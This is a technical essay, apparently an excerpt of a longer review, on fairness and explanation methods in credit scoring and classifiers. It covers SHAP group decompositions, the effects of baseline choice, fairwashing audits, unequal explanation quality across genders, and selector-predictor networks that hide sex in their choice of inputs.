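*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk systems, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

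Article 86 already applies, because the Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until December 2, 2027 the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk. Whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then is unsettled. Article 86, Regulation B and the CJEU's ruling each give a person an explanation of one decision, so none of them would reveal a disparity between groups.

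### A score that uses income but not sex

A small example shows where the disparity goes. A lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 30 + income − 10 × missed payments

where income is in thousands of dollars. Half the applicants are men.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 44 | 36 | 40 |
| Average missed payments | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average score | 65 | 59 | 62 |

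The usual SHAP calculation again gives each input its weight times the applicant's value minus the baseline average. One woman earns 31 and has missed two payments. She scores 41, which is 21 points below the average for everyone. Her income contributes −9 points and her missed payments −12. A man with the same record would receive the same explanation. The disparity appears only when someone averages the attributions within each group.

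| Average attribution | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Missed payments | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Total | +3 | −3 | 6 |

The total difference, 6 points, is the gap between the groups' average scores. This follows from SHAP's sum property, which Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, write as

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ(x)

where f(x) is person x's score, φ₀ is the baseline and φᵢ(x) is the credit for input i. Averaging both sides over the men gives the men's average score as φ₀ plus the sum of their average attributions. The same holds for the women. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels φ₀ and leaves

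gap in average scores = Σ (men's average φᵢ − women's average φᵢ).

The result holds for any model, linear or not, and for any version of SHAP with the sum property, as long as everyone has the same baseline.

Averaging the attributions by group breaks the gap in scores down by feature. Women's lower incomes widen the gap by 8 points, and their better payment records narrow it by 2. The attributions add no information about the size of the gap, because anyone who can average them by group can also average the scores.

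To break down the demographic parity gap instead, an analyst has to explain the final decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The same subtraction then gives the difference in approval rates exactly.

### How the choice of baseline can remove the gap

If the analyst compares each applicant with the average for their own group, the average attributions no longer differ between the groups. The baseline becomes 65 for men and 59 for women, so the total attribution averages zero within each group. If the score is linear, each input's attribution also averages zero. The 6-point gap is now between the two baselines, and a chart that shows only attributions leaves it out.

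The baseline also changes what an individual learns. These are the attributions for the woman who scored 41.

| Compared with | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 62 | −9 | −12 |
| Women | 59 | −5 | −13 |
| Men | 65 | −13 | −11 |

Compared with other women, she seems to have a problem mainly with missed payments. Compared with men, her income matters more.

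Under the CFPB commentary, American lenders may compare a refused applicant with the average for all applicants or with applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. If the passing mark were 55 and the second group had an average income of 43 and 1.8 missed payments, the woman's attributions would be −12 for income and −2 for missed payments, and her main reason for refusal would change from missed payments to income. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so when a score has dozens of inputs, the baseline may determine which ones appear in the letter at all. Both methods compare men and women with the same average, so they preserve the group gap in the underlying numbers, but applicants don't receive those numbers.

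Popoola and Sheppard describe a training method, GCIG, that uses differences between group baselines as a penalty. It computes a separate baseline for each group among people with the same outcome, then penalises the model if the choice of baseline changes its attributions. For a linear score, the penalty is

Σ [wᵢ × (men's average of input i − women's average of input i)]²

where wᵢ is the weight on input i. The penalty reaches zero only if the score ignores every input on which the groups' averages differ. If women who repay earn less than men who repay, the lender would have to stop using income to reach zero, however well income predicts repayment.

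### Why one Shapley definition gives credit to an unused attribute

If an analyst lists sex among the features to explain, sex can receive credit even though the model never uses it. Whether it does depends on how the analyst fills in absent features, which determines v(S) in the Shapley formula. There are two common definitions of v(S).

- **Conditional:** v(S) is the average score of applicants who share this person's values on S.
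- **Interventional:** v(S) is the average score after the analyst gives every applicant this person's values on S and leaves their other inputs alone.

Suppose the score is 20 + income and average incomes are the same as before. The average score is then 60 overall and 56 among women. A woman who earns 31 scores 51.

| Features known | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
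| Sex | 56 | 60 |
| Income | 51 | 51 |
| Sex and income | 51 | 51 |

The definitions differ only in the row for sex, because the interventional definition changes everyone's recorded sex to "woman" but leaves their incomes alone, which changes no scores. After averaging over the two orders, the conditional definition gives sex ½(56 − 60) + ½(51 − 51) = −2 and income −7. The interventional definition gives sex 0 and income −9.

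Over all applicants, the conditional definition assigns 4 points of the 8-point gap in average scores to sex and 4 to income. The interventional definition assigns all 8 to income. Popoola and Sheppard warn of "proxy leakage", in which SHAP divides credit between a protected attribute and its proxies even when the model excludes the attribute. They give the conditional definition, under which this happens if the analyst lists the attribute. Under the interventional definition, the proxy receives all the credit.

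An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses sex should choose the interventional version, since sex could have a non-zero conditional value only because it correlates with income. The conditional version gives evidence about whether women tend to score lower, but comparing average scores is a simpler way to check.

### Using attributions to detect unfairness

Jain and colleagues proposed testing for unfairness using the SHAP values of the protected attribute. They equate demographic parity with an average absolute SHAP value near zero for that attribute. For equal opportunity, they take people whose true outcome was favourable and compare the distribution of the attribute's SHAP values between groups. To judge what counts as large, they shuffle the attribute among people and repeat the calculation.

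They tried this on the COMPAS data. Without access to COMPAS itself, they trained boosted decision trees to imitate its risk categories and computed SHAP values for the trees. The average absolute SHAP value for race was 0.05, against 0.01 after shuffling. Among people who did not reoffend, the distance between the Black and white defendants' distributions was 0.100, against 0.012 after shuffling. Being white pushed the prediction towards low risk.

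These results show that the imitation used race, but they are weaker evidence about COMPAS. The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask for race, and the public data lack many of the answers it collects. The trees may have used race as a substitute for the missing answers.

The test can also give the wrong answer about demographic parity. In the lender's score, sex has no attribution because it isn't an input, so the lender would pass despite the 6-point gap in average scores. If the lender added 6 points to every woman's score, the averages would be equal, but sex would have an attribution of +3 for each woman and −3 for each man, and the lender would fail. This happens because the test detects whether the score uses sex, not whether average scores differ. The repair also illustrates the Mortgage Bankers Association's complaint, since it closes the gap by treating applicants differently according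 to their group.

In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (2020), Begley and colleagues used Shapley values to divide a model's overall unfairness, rather than one person's score, among its inputs. This works even when the protected attribute is not an input. Lundberg proposed a similar decomposition of fairness measures the same year, using differences in average SHAP values between groups. In the lender's case, such a breakdown would attribute the unfairness to income, which is more useful to the lender than an attribution of zero for sex.

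The attribution would not establish whether the lender is justified in using income. If the lender replaced income with the price of the applicant's phone, scaled to have the same average for each sex as income had, the phone price would receive the same 8 points. To distinguish the two cases, the lender would need repayment records showing whether the input predicts repayment, whether it does so as well for women as for men, and whether another input would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. Under the old effects test, the lender's liability depended on this kind of justification. People also disagree about which proxies are acceptable, even when they see the same explanation.

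A breakdown doesn't show what would happen if the lender removed an input. A model retrained without income might rely more on occupation and recreate much of the gap.

Jain and colleagues' proposed remedy has a related weakness. Some methods reduce unfairness by lowering the scores of randomly chosen members of the advantaged group. Jain and colleagues would instead lower the scores of those who gained most from the protected attribute. In their example, two people score 0.9. Race contributed 0.3 and income 0.1 to the first person's score, while race contributed 0.1 and income 0.3 to the second's. They would lower the first person's score. This seems fairer than choosing at random, but if income is itself a proxy for race, the second person may have gained just as much from belonging to the advantaged group.

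### Whether post-hoc explanations can certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a lender could disguise a discriminating model so that it answers an auditor's queries as a fair one would. They conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". A model is procedurally fair, in their sense, if it applies the same reasoning to people whatever their group.

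The first difficulty is with their definition of a fair explanation, which requires people who share all task-relevant features to have the same distribution of explanations in every group. The relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies, so someone must decide whether income is a proxy, and an explanation method can't determine this. If income counts as relevant, the lender's score passes, because men and women with the same income and missed payments receive the same interventional attributions. The score fails if income counts as a proxy, because men and women with the same missed payments have different incomes on average.

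The result also depends on the explanation method. With the conditional definition and sex on the list, a man and a woman with the same income receive attributions of +2 and −2 for sex, so the explanations fail even though the model ignores sex. The definition therefore measures the model and the method together, but the claim about certification concerns only the model's reasoning.

The proof sketch requires two models that receive identical explanations, one fair and one unfair by this definition, which is impossible. If a method gives two models the same explanation for every person, the distributions of explanations within each group are also the same, so both models are fair by the definition or both are unfair. The proof needs a separate standard for calling one of them unfair, such as whether the model's decisions about real applicants depend on sex. With that standard, the construction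 makes sense, and the remaining premises concern what the auditor can see and do.

The argument assumes that the auditor can't see the model's internals. That is often true of outsiders, but not of the lender or a regulator that can demand the model. Anyone who reads the lender's two-input formula can confirm that it doesn't use sex. Some post-hoc methods also use the internals, such as SHAP algorithms that read the structure of a decision tree directly. But access to the internals doesn't make every explanation trustworthy. Anders and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) that someone can alter a classifier to change its gradient-based explanations almost arbitrarily while keeping its predictions on real data the same.

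The disguise also depends on the model behaving differently when an auditor tests it. The artificial applicants that LIME and interventional SHAP generate make this easier, since some have combinations of features that no real person has. If an auditor submits only real applications and the lender cannot recognise them, the disguised model will give its discriminatory answers. Conditional SHAP needs only realistic combinations, so it is harder to fool in this way, although it can attribute influence to features the model doesn't use.

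How much the claim rules out depends on what "certify" means. No finite set of queries can prove that a model treats every possible applicant fairly, but an auditor can estimate an upper limit on how often it discriminates. Suppose a model does take sex as an input, and an auditor submits 3,000 randomly chosen applications twice, changing only the recorded sex. If no decision changes, and the lender couldn't recognise the test, the auditor can be 95% confident that changing the recorded sex would alter fewer than about 0.1% of decisions. This tests the model directly, without attributions, but it would miss discrimination through proxies.

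An unfair model can pass post-hoc inspection, so passing doesn't guarantee any minimum level of fairness. A confirmed violation, such as different decisions on two applications that differ only in sex, does prove a minimum amount of unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard write that auditors who rely only on post-hoc inspection get a lower bound on procedural fairness, but their own argument implies a lower bound on unfairness instead.

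Popoola and Sheppard also argue that data cannot settle whether explanations are fair without causal assumptions, because each applicant belongs to only one group and nobody observes the explanation the same person would have received as a member of another. That is correct for a question such as what a woman would have earned had she been a man. But their formal definition compares different people who share relevant features, and an analyst with enough data can estimate that comparison wherever both groups are present. To test whether the model uses the recorded sex, an auditor can change that entry and run the model again.

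The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that an outsider cannot rule out hidden discrimination from explanations if they can only query the model and the lender can recognise their queries. A lender or regulator with direct access to the model does not necessarily face the same limit.

### Measuring the gap without an explanation

Even if the argument is right, an auditor can still count approvals by group. The main limitation is sampling error. For the lender with 100 applicants of each sex and an 18-point gap in approval rates, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 14 points. With 2,000 applicants of each sex, it would be about 3 points.

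A model can apply different criteria to men and women even when the counts are equal, as in Popoola and Sheppard's example of two loan applicants. Explanations or paired queries could help detect the difference in criteria, subject to the limits above.

Counts, like group-averaged attributions, also require knowing each applicant's group. Regulation B restricts the protected information that lenders may collect, but requires them to collect some for monitoring. In a separate rule on May 1, 2026, the CFPB dropped pricing and denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders must report, which will make it harder to compare those reasons across groups.

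The EU has moved towards letting organisations use more data for this purpose. Its data protection law specially protects information such as ethnic origin and health, but not sex. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026, lets organisations process specially protected data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the new article extends this permission from providers of high-risk systems to providers and deployers of all AI systems, but does not oblige the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

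## Unequal explanation quality in tabular and language classifiers

A model can predict equally well for men and women but have worse explanations for one group. An explanation of why a lender refused a woman a loan might list inputs that hardly affected her score, or list different inputs when a loan officer runs the method again. The fidelity gaps in surrogates are one version of this problem. Feature attributions, however, give each input an importance score instead of making predictions, so researchers need other ways to judge them.

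### Five measures for tabular data

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared explanations between men and women on the German Credit and Student Performance datasets, and between racial groups on COMPAS. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset and applied six post-hoc methods: LIME, SHAP, MAPLE, Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. LIME and MAPLE approximate the model around each person. The last three methods use the gradient, which is how fast the prediction changes as each input changes. Vanilla Gradients uses the gradient at the person's own values, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of those values, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a baseline to those values.

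| Measure | Calculation | Significant gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth fidelity | Share of the explanation's top five features that are also among the model's five largest weights | 2 of 18 tests |
| Prediction gap | Average change in the predicted probability after adding small random noise to every feature outside the top five | 11 of 36 |
| Instability | Average total difference between a person's attributions and those of slightly altered copies of the person | 5 of 36 |
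| Inconsistency | Average total difference between repeated explanations of the same person | 1 of 36 |
| Complexity (the opposite of sparsity) | Number of features with an attribution above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

Ground-truth fidelity is the only metric here for which higher scores are better, and it requires a model with readable weights, such as a logistic regression. A large prediction gap suggests that the explanation left out something important, because the prediction changed while the top five features stayed the same.

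For each test, the researchers split the data at random five times and compared one group's five average scores with the other's. The gap was significant in 30 of the 162 tests, while chance alone would produce about five significant gaps. Integrated Gradients had significant gaps in 9 of its 27 tests, SHAP in 8, Vanilla Gradients in 6, LIME and SmoothGrad in 3 each, and MAPLE in 1.

These tests show whether one group consistently scored higher, but not by how much. With five averages per group, the lowest possible p-value is 0.008, which occurs whenever all of one group's averages exceed all of the other's, however slightly. Dai and colleagues show the sizes of the gaps only in plots. LIME's inconsistency gap on German Credit is statistically significant but hard to see in the plots, because its explanations barely varied for either sex.

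The researchers concluded that gaps are more likely when the model is complex. The plots show wider prediction gaps between groups for neural networks, but the number of significant results hardly differs. Neural networks had 15 gaps in 72 tests and logistic regressions had 13, excluding ground-truth fidelity, which applies only to logistic regression.

Some of the gaps may reflect differences in the data rather than worse explanations. In a logistic regression, the gradient ranks features in the same order as the weights for everyone, so Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad cannot have a ground-truth gap. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also depend on how far a person's values are from the baseline, so their rankings differ from person to person. Both significant ground-truth gaps came from these two methods, on German Credit, so they could mean only that men's and women's records differ.

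Dai and colleagues argue that a gap in fidelity or consistency always indicates a problem with the explanation method, whereas a gap in stability or sparsity may come from the model. The first claim seems too strong for the prediction gap measure of fidelity. If a model relies on five inputs for men and eight for women, even a perfect ranking leaves three of the women's inputs outside the top five, so adding noise to the inputs outside the top five will change predictions more for women than for men.

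### Sentences that differ only in gender

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, ran a larger test on five language models, from TinyBERT with 14 million parameters to RoBERTa-large with 355 million. The others were BERT, GPT-2 and FairBERTa, whose developers had trained it on text with gendered words replaced by neutral ones. The models performed three tasks:

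- **Identifying gender.** The GECO dataset has 1,610 pairs of sentences that are identical except for gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". One version, GECO-ALL, changes every gendered word, and the other, GECO-SUBJ, changes only the subject.
- **Detecting stereotypes.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,675 pairs in which a stereotype fits one gender but not the other.
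- **Predicting reoffending.** The researchers turned COMPAS records into short texts. These do not form pairs, and they cover 4,997 men and 1,175 women.

The six attribution methods were LIME, SHAP, gradients, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two that multiply each score by the input. Four measures concerned faithfulness. Let f be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for a text x, and r the words that the explanation rates as most important. Then

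comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

If an explanation identifies the words that matter, deleting them should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only those words should hardly lower it. The researchers averaged both measures over ten importance cut-offs.

Deleting words can produce text unlike the model's training data. The "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead blank out random parts of each word's numerical representation, and the word's importance score determines the proportion blanked out. Let D be the resulting fall in the correct answer's score, or zero if the score rises. Soft comprehensiveness is D after removing mainly important words, and soft sufficiency is 1 − D after keeping mainly important words. Higher is better for both under these formulas, although the paper lists lower soft sufficiency as better.

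Two measures concerned complexity. Sparsity was the share of words with a score of at least 0.1 in size, so here a lower figure means a simpler explanation. The Gini index measures how concentrated the scores are. With the sizes of n scores sorted from smallest to largest, it is

1 − 2 Σ (s_k / total) × (n − k + 0.5) / n

where s_k is the k-th smallest. For a four-word text, it is 0 if every word has the same score and 0.75 if one word has all of it. The last measure, sensitivity, concerned robustness. It is the largest relative change in the attributions that a small change to the input can cause, which the researchers estimated by searching for harmful changes.

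Of 5,040 tests, 72% showed a significant difference between the genders. In 55%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which Dhaini and colleagues call considerable. At 0.2, a random sentence from the higher-scoring gender scores above a random sentence from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The table gives the share of runs with differences of at least that size.

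| Measure | GECO | Stereotypes | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 42% | 45% |
| Gini index | 53% | 54% | 38% |
| Sparsity | 42% | 30% | 27% |

The soft faithfulness measures showed significant gaps in over 95% of runs on GECO, but in less than 40% on COMPAS and 20% on the stereotype data. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency showed gaps in 63% of runs on COMPAS and 71.5% on the stereotype data.

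No method reliably gave explanations of equal quality across groups. LIME had few considerable gaps in the tabular study but had them in 57% of the language tests. Integrated Gradients was the worst method in the tabular study but had the fewest gaps in the language tests, at 49%. Neither gender consistently had worse explanations. On GECO, comprehensiveness was usually higher for female sentences, while which gender had higher sensitivity depended on the model.

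Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models might reduce the gaps, partly because RoBERTa had few gaps on COMPAS. But RoBERTa gave every COMPAS defendant the same prediction, so there was no working classifier to explain. The stereotype results also provide less evidence than independent runs would. For TinyBERT and FairBERTa, the five runs often gave the same gap to two decimal places, so they were probably near-copies of one another.

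### What unbiased training data rules out

Most models were almost equally accurate for both genders on GECO. BERT, for example, correctly identified 99.6% of male and 99.1% of female sentences in GECO-ALL. Its explanations still scored differently for the two genders, so less accurate predictions for one gender cannot be the main cause. The rest of the sentence cannot be the main cause either, because it is the same in both versions.

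To test whether the gaps came from bias in the models' original training text, the researchers trained BERT and GPT-2 from random weights on GECO alone. More than 80% of runs still showed significant gaps, so biased pretraining isn't necessary for a gap to appear. The researchers concluded that the explanation methods were mainly responsible.

That doesn't follow, because the models may respond differently when words are missing. Suppose a model gives "male" a probability of 70% when a sentence has no gendered words. Its explanations correctly pick out "he" in one sentence and "she" in another. Deleting "he" lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 70%, while deleting "she" lowers it from 99% to 30%. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.29 for the male sentence and 0.69 for the female one, even though the two explanations are equally good.

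The results fit this account. A lean towards "male" would give male sentences higher soft sufficiency and female sentences higher soft comprehensiveness, and the paper reports this pattern in both the original models and those trained from scratch. For TinyBERT on GECO-SUBJ, male sentences scored 0.75 to 0.84 standard deviations higher on soft sufficiency under all six explanation methods, and female sentences scored 0.74 to 0.86 higher on soft comprehensiveness. (Some column headings in the paper's appendix are out of order, but the run counts identify these columns.) If the explanations caused the gaps, they would probably vary more from method to method.

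Which group is favoured can also differ between training runs. With gradient explanations of GPT-2 on GECO-SUBJ, all five runs had a significant gap in soft sufficiency. The average gap was only 0.3 standard deviations, but it varied between runs by 3.9, so some runs must have favoured male sentences and others female ones.

Explanation methods may still contribute to unequal explanation quality. On GECO, LIME and SHAP almost always produced explanations of RoBERTa that differed in complexity between groups, while the gradient methods rarely did. Scoring random attributions the same way would show how much of each faithfulness gap remains when the explanation contains no information about the model.

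The causes may also differ in tabular data. Mhasawade and colleagues found that both concept shift and leaving out an input that directly affected the outcome increased the fidelity gaps in their simulations. GECO's matched sentences exclude many such differences between groups, but a lender's applicants would have them.

### Whether a quality gap harms anyone

Dai and colleagues imagine doctors using a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. Explanations for male patients reveal this, so the doctors use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations incorrectly show the model relying on fever and heart rate, so the doctors trust it and misdiagnose more women. The harm depends on doctors reading the explanations and acting on them, which neither study tested.

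A gap in explanation complexity might accurately reflect the model if it uses more inputs for women. Equal explanation quality is also not enough, because a method that gave everyone random attributions would have no gap, but its explanations would be useless.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models to turn SHAP results into letters for people whom a classifier had marked for an unfavourable decision. They used 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. The classifiers did not use protected attributes.

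In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had this much experience (53% compared with 26%), so only 37% of women received a letter that gave the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men. A woman denied promotion might therefore conclude that she should change something that had helped her.

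The researchers could separate the causes more clearly than was possible in the GECO study. The same error gave younger employees less accurate letters than older ones, but relabelling the younger employees as older, with everything else unchanged, only moved accuracy from 34% to 32%. The language model made the same mistake about everyone with certain values, which were more common in some groups. Hiding age or sex from the model would not fix this, but a more accurate model might. None of the study's 19 faithfulness gaps occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models.

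Accurate letters can still be more informative for some groups than for others. When Van den Bulck and colleagues disclosed law school applicants' race to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its letters often assured non-white applicants that race had played no role. These assurances left less room for other information within the 250-word limit. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when the researchers withheld race.

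The kind of error determines whether a gap in explanation quality hides unfairness. Suppose a lender's model takes points off women's scores, so that the correct attribution for sex is −5 for each woman and +5 for each man. An explanation method adds random errors with a standard deviation of 20 for women and 10 for men. Then 40% of women's explanations would wrongly show sex raising the score, and 31% of men's would wrongly show it lowering the score. An auditor could still recover the correct averages, but would need 400 women's explanations to match the precision of 100 men's, so the unfairness is harder to detect from the women's. An individual woman has only her own explanation, so she cannot average away its error.

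If the method always attributed the penalty for women to income instead, it would mask the penalty, and no number of explanations would reveal it. Measures of instability and inconsistency can help detect random errors, but a method that makes the same mistake every time can score perfectly on both.

### Training a model for more equal explanations

In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022) tried to close quality gaps by changing the model. They scored each explanation by blanking out its most important feature and checking whether a correct prediction became wrong. They then took a fixed percentage of the explanations, those with the best scores, and measured two gaps between the groups. The ratio gap is the difference in the share of each group with an explanation in this top set. The value gap is the difference between the groups' average scores within the set.

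Their Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm, CFA, trains a neural network to minimise

prediction error + λ × (D + D′)

where D is the distance between the network's internal representations of the two groups, comparing people with the same true outcome. D′ is the same distance after blanking out each person's most important feature, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea is that if the groups look alike to the network both before and after this step, removing the feature should affect their predictions similarly.

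The table compares an ordinary network with one trained using CFA. Results are averages over five runs. Accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well the network ranks people, are in per cent, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Data | Accuracy | AUROC | Parity gap | Ratio gap | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 83.5 → 87.2 | 86.1 → 89.0 | 6.1 → 1.2 | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 |
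| German Credit | 63.3 → 70.0 | 66.8 → 60.9 | 39.8 → 7.2 | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 |
| Students, Portuguese | 89.6 → 89.8 | 90.9 → 91.3 | 2.1 → 1.0 | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 |
| Students, mathematics | 88.6 → 91.0 | 95.7 → 97.0 | 2.1 → 4.6 | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 |

CFA did not reliably equalise explanations, though it did not reduce accuracy on any dataset. The ratio gap fell on three datasets, while the value gap fell only on the mathematics data, by 0.2 points. Many of these changes were smaller than the variation between runs. Increasing λ reduced the explanation gaps steadily on the reoffending data but had no clear effect on the other datasets.

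The German Credit result is less encouraging than its accuracy suggests. Approving everyone would also be right 70% of the time, because 70% of the borrowers in that dataset were good risks. The fall in AUROC means the network became worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Part of the large reduction in its parity gap may therefore have come from approving nearly everyone. Both explanation gaps also grew.

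The measures also miss some of the people most likely to suffer from bad explanations. The value gap covers only the best explanations, so it would stay the same even if the explanations for the remaining women became much worse. An accurate explanation can also get a low score, because blanking out the most important input may not change a decision that rests on several. Zhao and colleagues treat a quality gap as evidence that the model is biased, but if the explanation method is at fault, retraining the model changes people's predictions to compensate for the method's error.

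Popoola and Sheppard describe a later training method, EDiff, which penalises differences in attributions when only a person's recorded group changes. It uses a second network to estimate SHAP values quickly enough to compute the penalty during training. They warn that changing the recorded group without changing whatever depends on it, such as income, may not represent a realistic alternative. The penalty also targets the content of explanations rather than their quality. If a lender's model does not use sex as an input, the penalty is zero even if women's explanations are much less accurate than men's.

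## Selector-predictor networks: how group membership can drop out of an explanation

A lender that distrusts post-hoc explanations can use a selector-predictor network, in which one neural network picks a few inputs for each applicant and a second decides from those alone. The selected inputs serve as the explanation, but the choice of which inputs to select also carries information. If the first network selects income for men and savings for women, the decision can depend on sex even though no explanation mentions it.

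### How the two networks learn

The network handles each applicant in three steps.

1. The selector receives all the inputs and marks each one to show or hide.
2. A masking step replaces the hidden inputs with a fixed blank value.
3. The predictor receives the partly blank record and gives a probability for each possible answer.

Training adjusts both networks together to maximise the average of

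log q(y | shown inputs) − λ × (number of shown inputs)

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer y, and λ is the penalty for each input shown. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards short explanations.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied two well-known versions. INVASE uses this penalty, so the number of inputs it shows can vary from person to person. L2X instead lets the analyst limit how many inputs it shows. Both are fast because a trained selector explains a new case in one step, whereas LIME must fit a new surrogate each time. In text classifiers of this kind, the selected words are called a rationale.

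The weakness comes from training the two networks together. The predictor can then learn to draw information from which features the selector shows, as well as from their values.

### Encoding the answer in the choice of inputs

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel out of 784. It was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit that well. The selector was recognising the digit and encoding it in the position of the pixel it chose.

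The training objective rewards this behaviour. The researchers proved that if the inputs determine the answer, and there are at least as many inputs as possible answers, the best-scoring pair of networks selects at most one input per case. When the answer is uncertain, different combinations of inputs can represent different probabilities.

To detect such codes, they introduced EVAL-X, a separate network trained to predict the answer from randomly masked records. Because the masking is random, EVAL-X cannot learn a code from it. The researchers then gave EVAL-X the inputs each selector had chosen. The table includes REAL-X, their proposed remedy, and BASE-X, a version of REAL-X with the usual joint training.

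| Method | Digits correct, own predictor | Digits correct, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is barely better than guessing. Similarly, on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 54.0% of the time from the same selections. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

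### Omitting the input that decides which rule applies

The second failure is that a selector can omit an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can select the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without selecting troponin, because the choice of image already reveals whether troponin was abnormal. The researchers proved that when each branch of a rule uses a different set of inputs, the training objective favours leaving out the input that chooses the branch.

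They tested this on three simulated datasets with 11 inputs, where the sign of the eleventh decided which of two formulas applied. The eleventh input therefore mattered in every case. L2X included it in the explanation in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. REAL-X always included it.

Predictive accuracy did not reveal the omission. On the first dataset, INVASE left out the deciding input more than half the time, yet its AUROC was higher than REAL-X's (0.803 compared with 0.782).

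### A lending rule that depends on sex

The same failure could hide a protected attribute. In a hypothetical example, a lender trains a selector-predictor network on its past decisions. The lender approved men with high incomes, whatever their savings, and women with high savings, whatever their incomes. Half the applicants are men, half have high incomes, and half have high savings, with sex, income and savings all independent. The network could explain its decisions in several ways.

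| Inputs shown | Average number shown | Past decisions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, plus income for men or savings for women | 2 | 100% |
| Income for men, savings for women | 1 | 100% |
| Savings for approvals, nothing for refusals | 0.5 | 100% |
| Income for everyone | 1 | 75% |

The first explanation is complete. The second is equally accurate and uses half as many inputs, so any positive penalty on the number of inputs favours it. The third is better still under INVASE's objective, although it does not show why a decision was made. If L2X may show only one input, the second explanation scores equally on its objective with a pure code, such as showing savings for every approval and income for every refusal.

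In the second explanation, the predictor uses sex without receiving it as an input. A high income alone makes approval 75% likely, because a man with a high income is always approved, while a woman's approval also depends on her savings, which the predictor doesn't see. But the selector passes on income only for men, so the presence of income indicates that the applicant is a man, and the predictor can approve him with certainty.

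An approved man would read that he was approved because his income was high, and a refused woman would read that she was refused because her savings were low. Both explanations are true, but neither person learns that the lender applies different criteria to men and women. In this example, the lender approves half of each sex, so there is no demographic parity gap. If 60% of men had high incomes and 30% of women had high savings, the gap would be 30 points, but the explanations would look the same.

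An auditor with many explanations and a record of each applicant's sex would spot the pattern, since income appears only in men's explanations and savings only in women's. Rerunning the model with each applicant's recorded sex changed would also reveal it, because the decision would reverse for the half of applicants whose income and savings differ. Removing sex from the selector's inputs would stop the selector from using it directly, but the selector could still use a proxy for sex to choose between income and savings.

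### Shapley values for the same rule

Under this rule, Shapley values attribute part of the decision to sex. Suppose the lender approves a man with a high income and low savings. If we code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the average decision depends on what we know about him.

| Known about the applicant | Average decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Male | 0.50 |
| High income | 0.75 |
| Low savings | 0.25 |
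| Male, high income | 1.00 |
| Male, low savings | 0.50 |
| High income, low savings | 0.50 |
| All three | 1.00 |

The three inputs can be revealed in six orders. Sex adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 0.25 in the two where it comes second, and 0.5 in the two where it comes last, so its average contribution is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.375 for income and −0.125 for savings.

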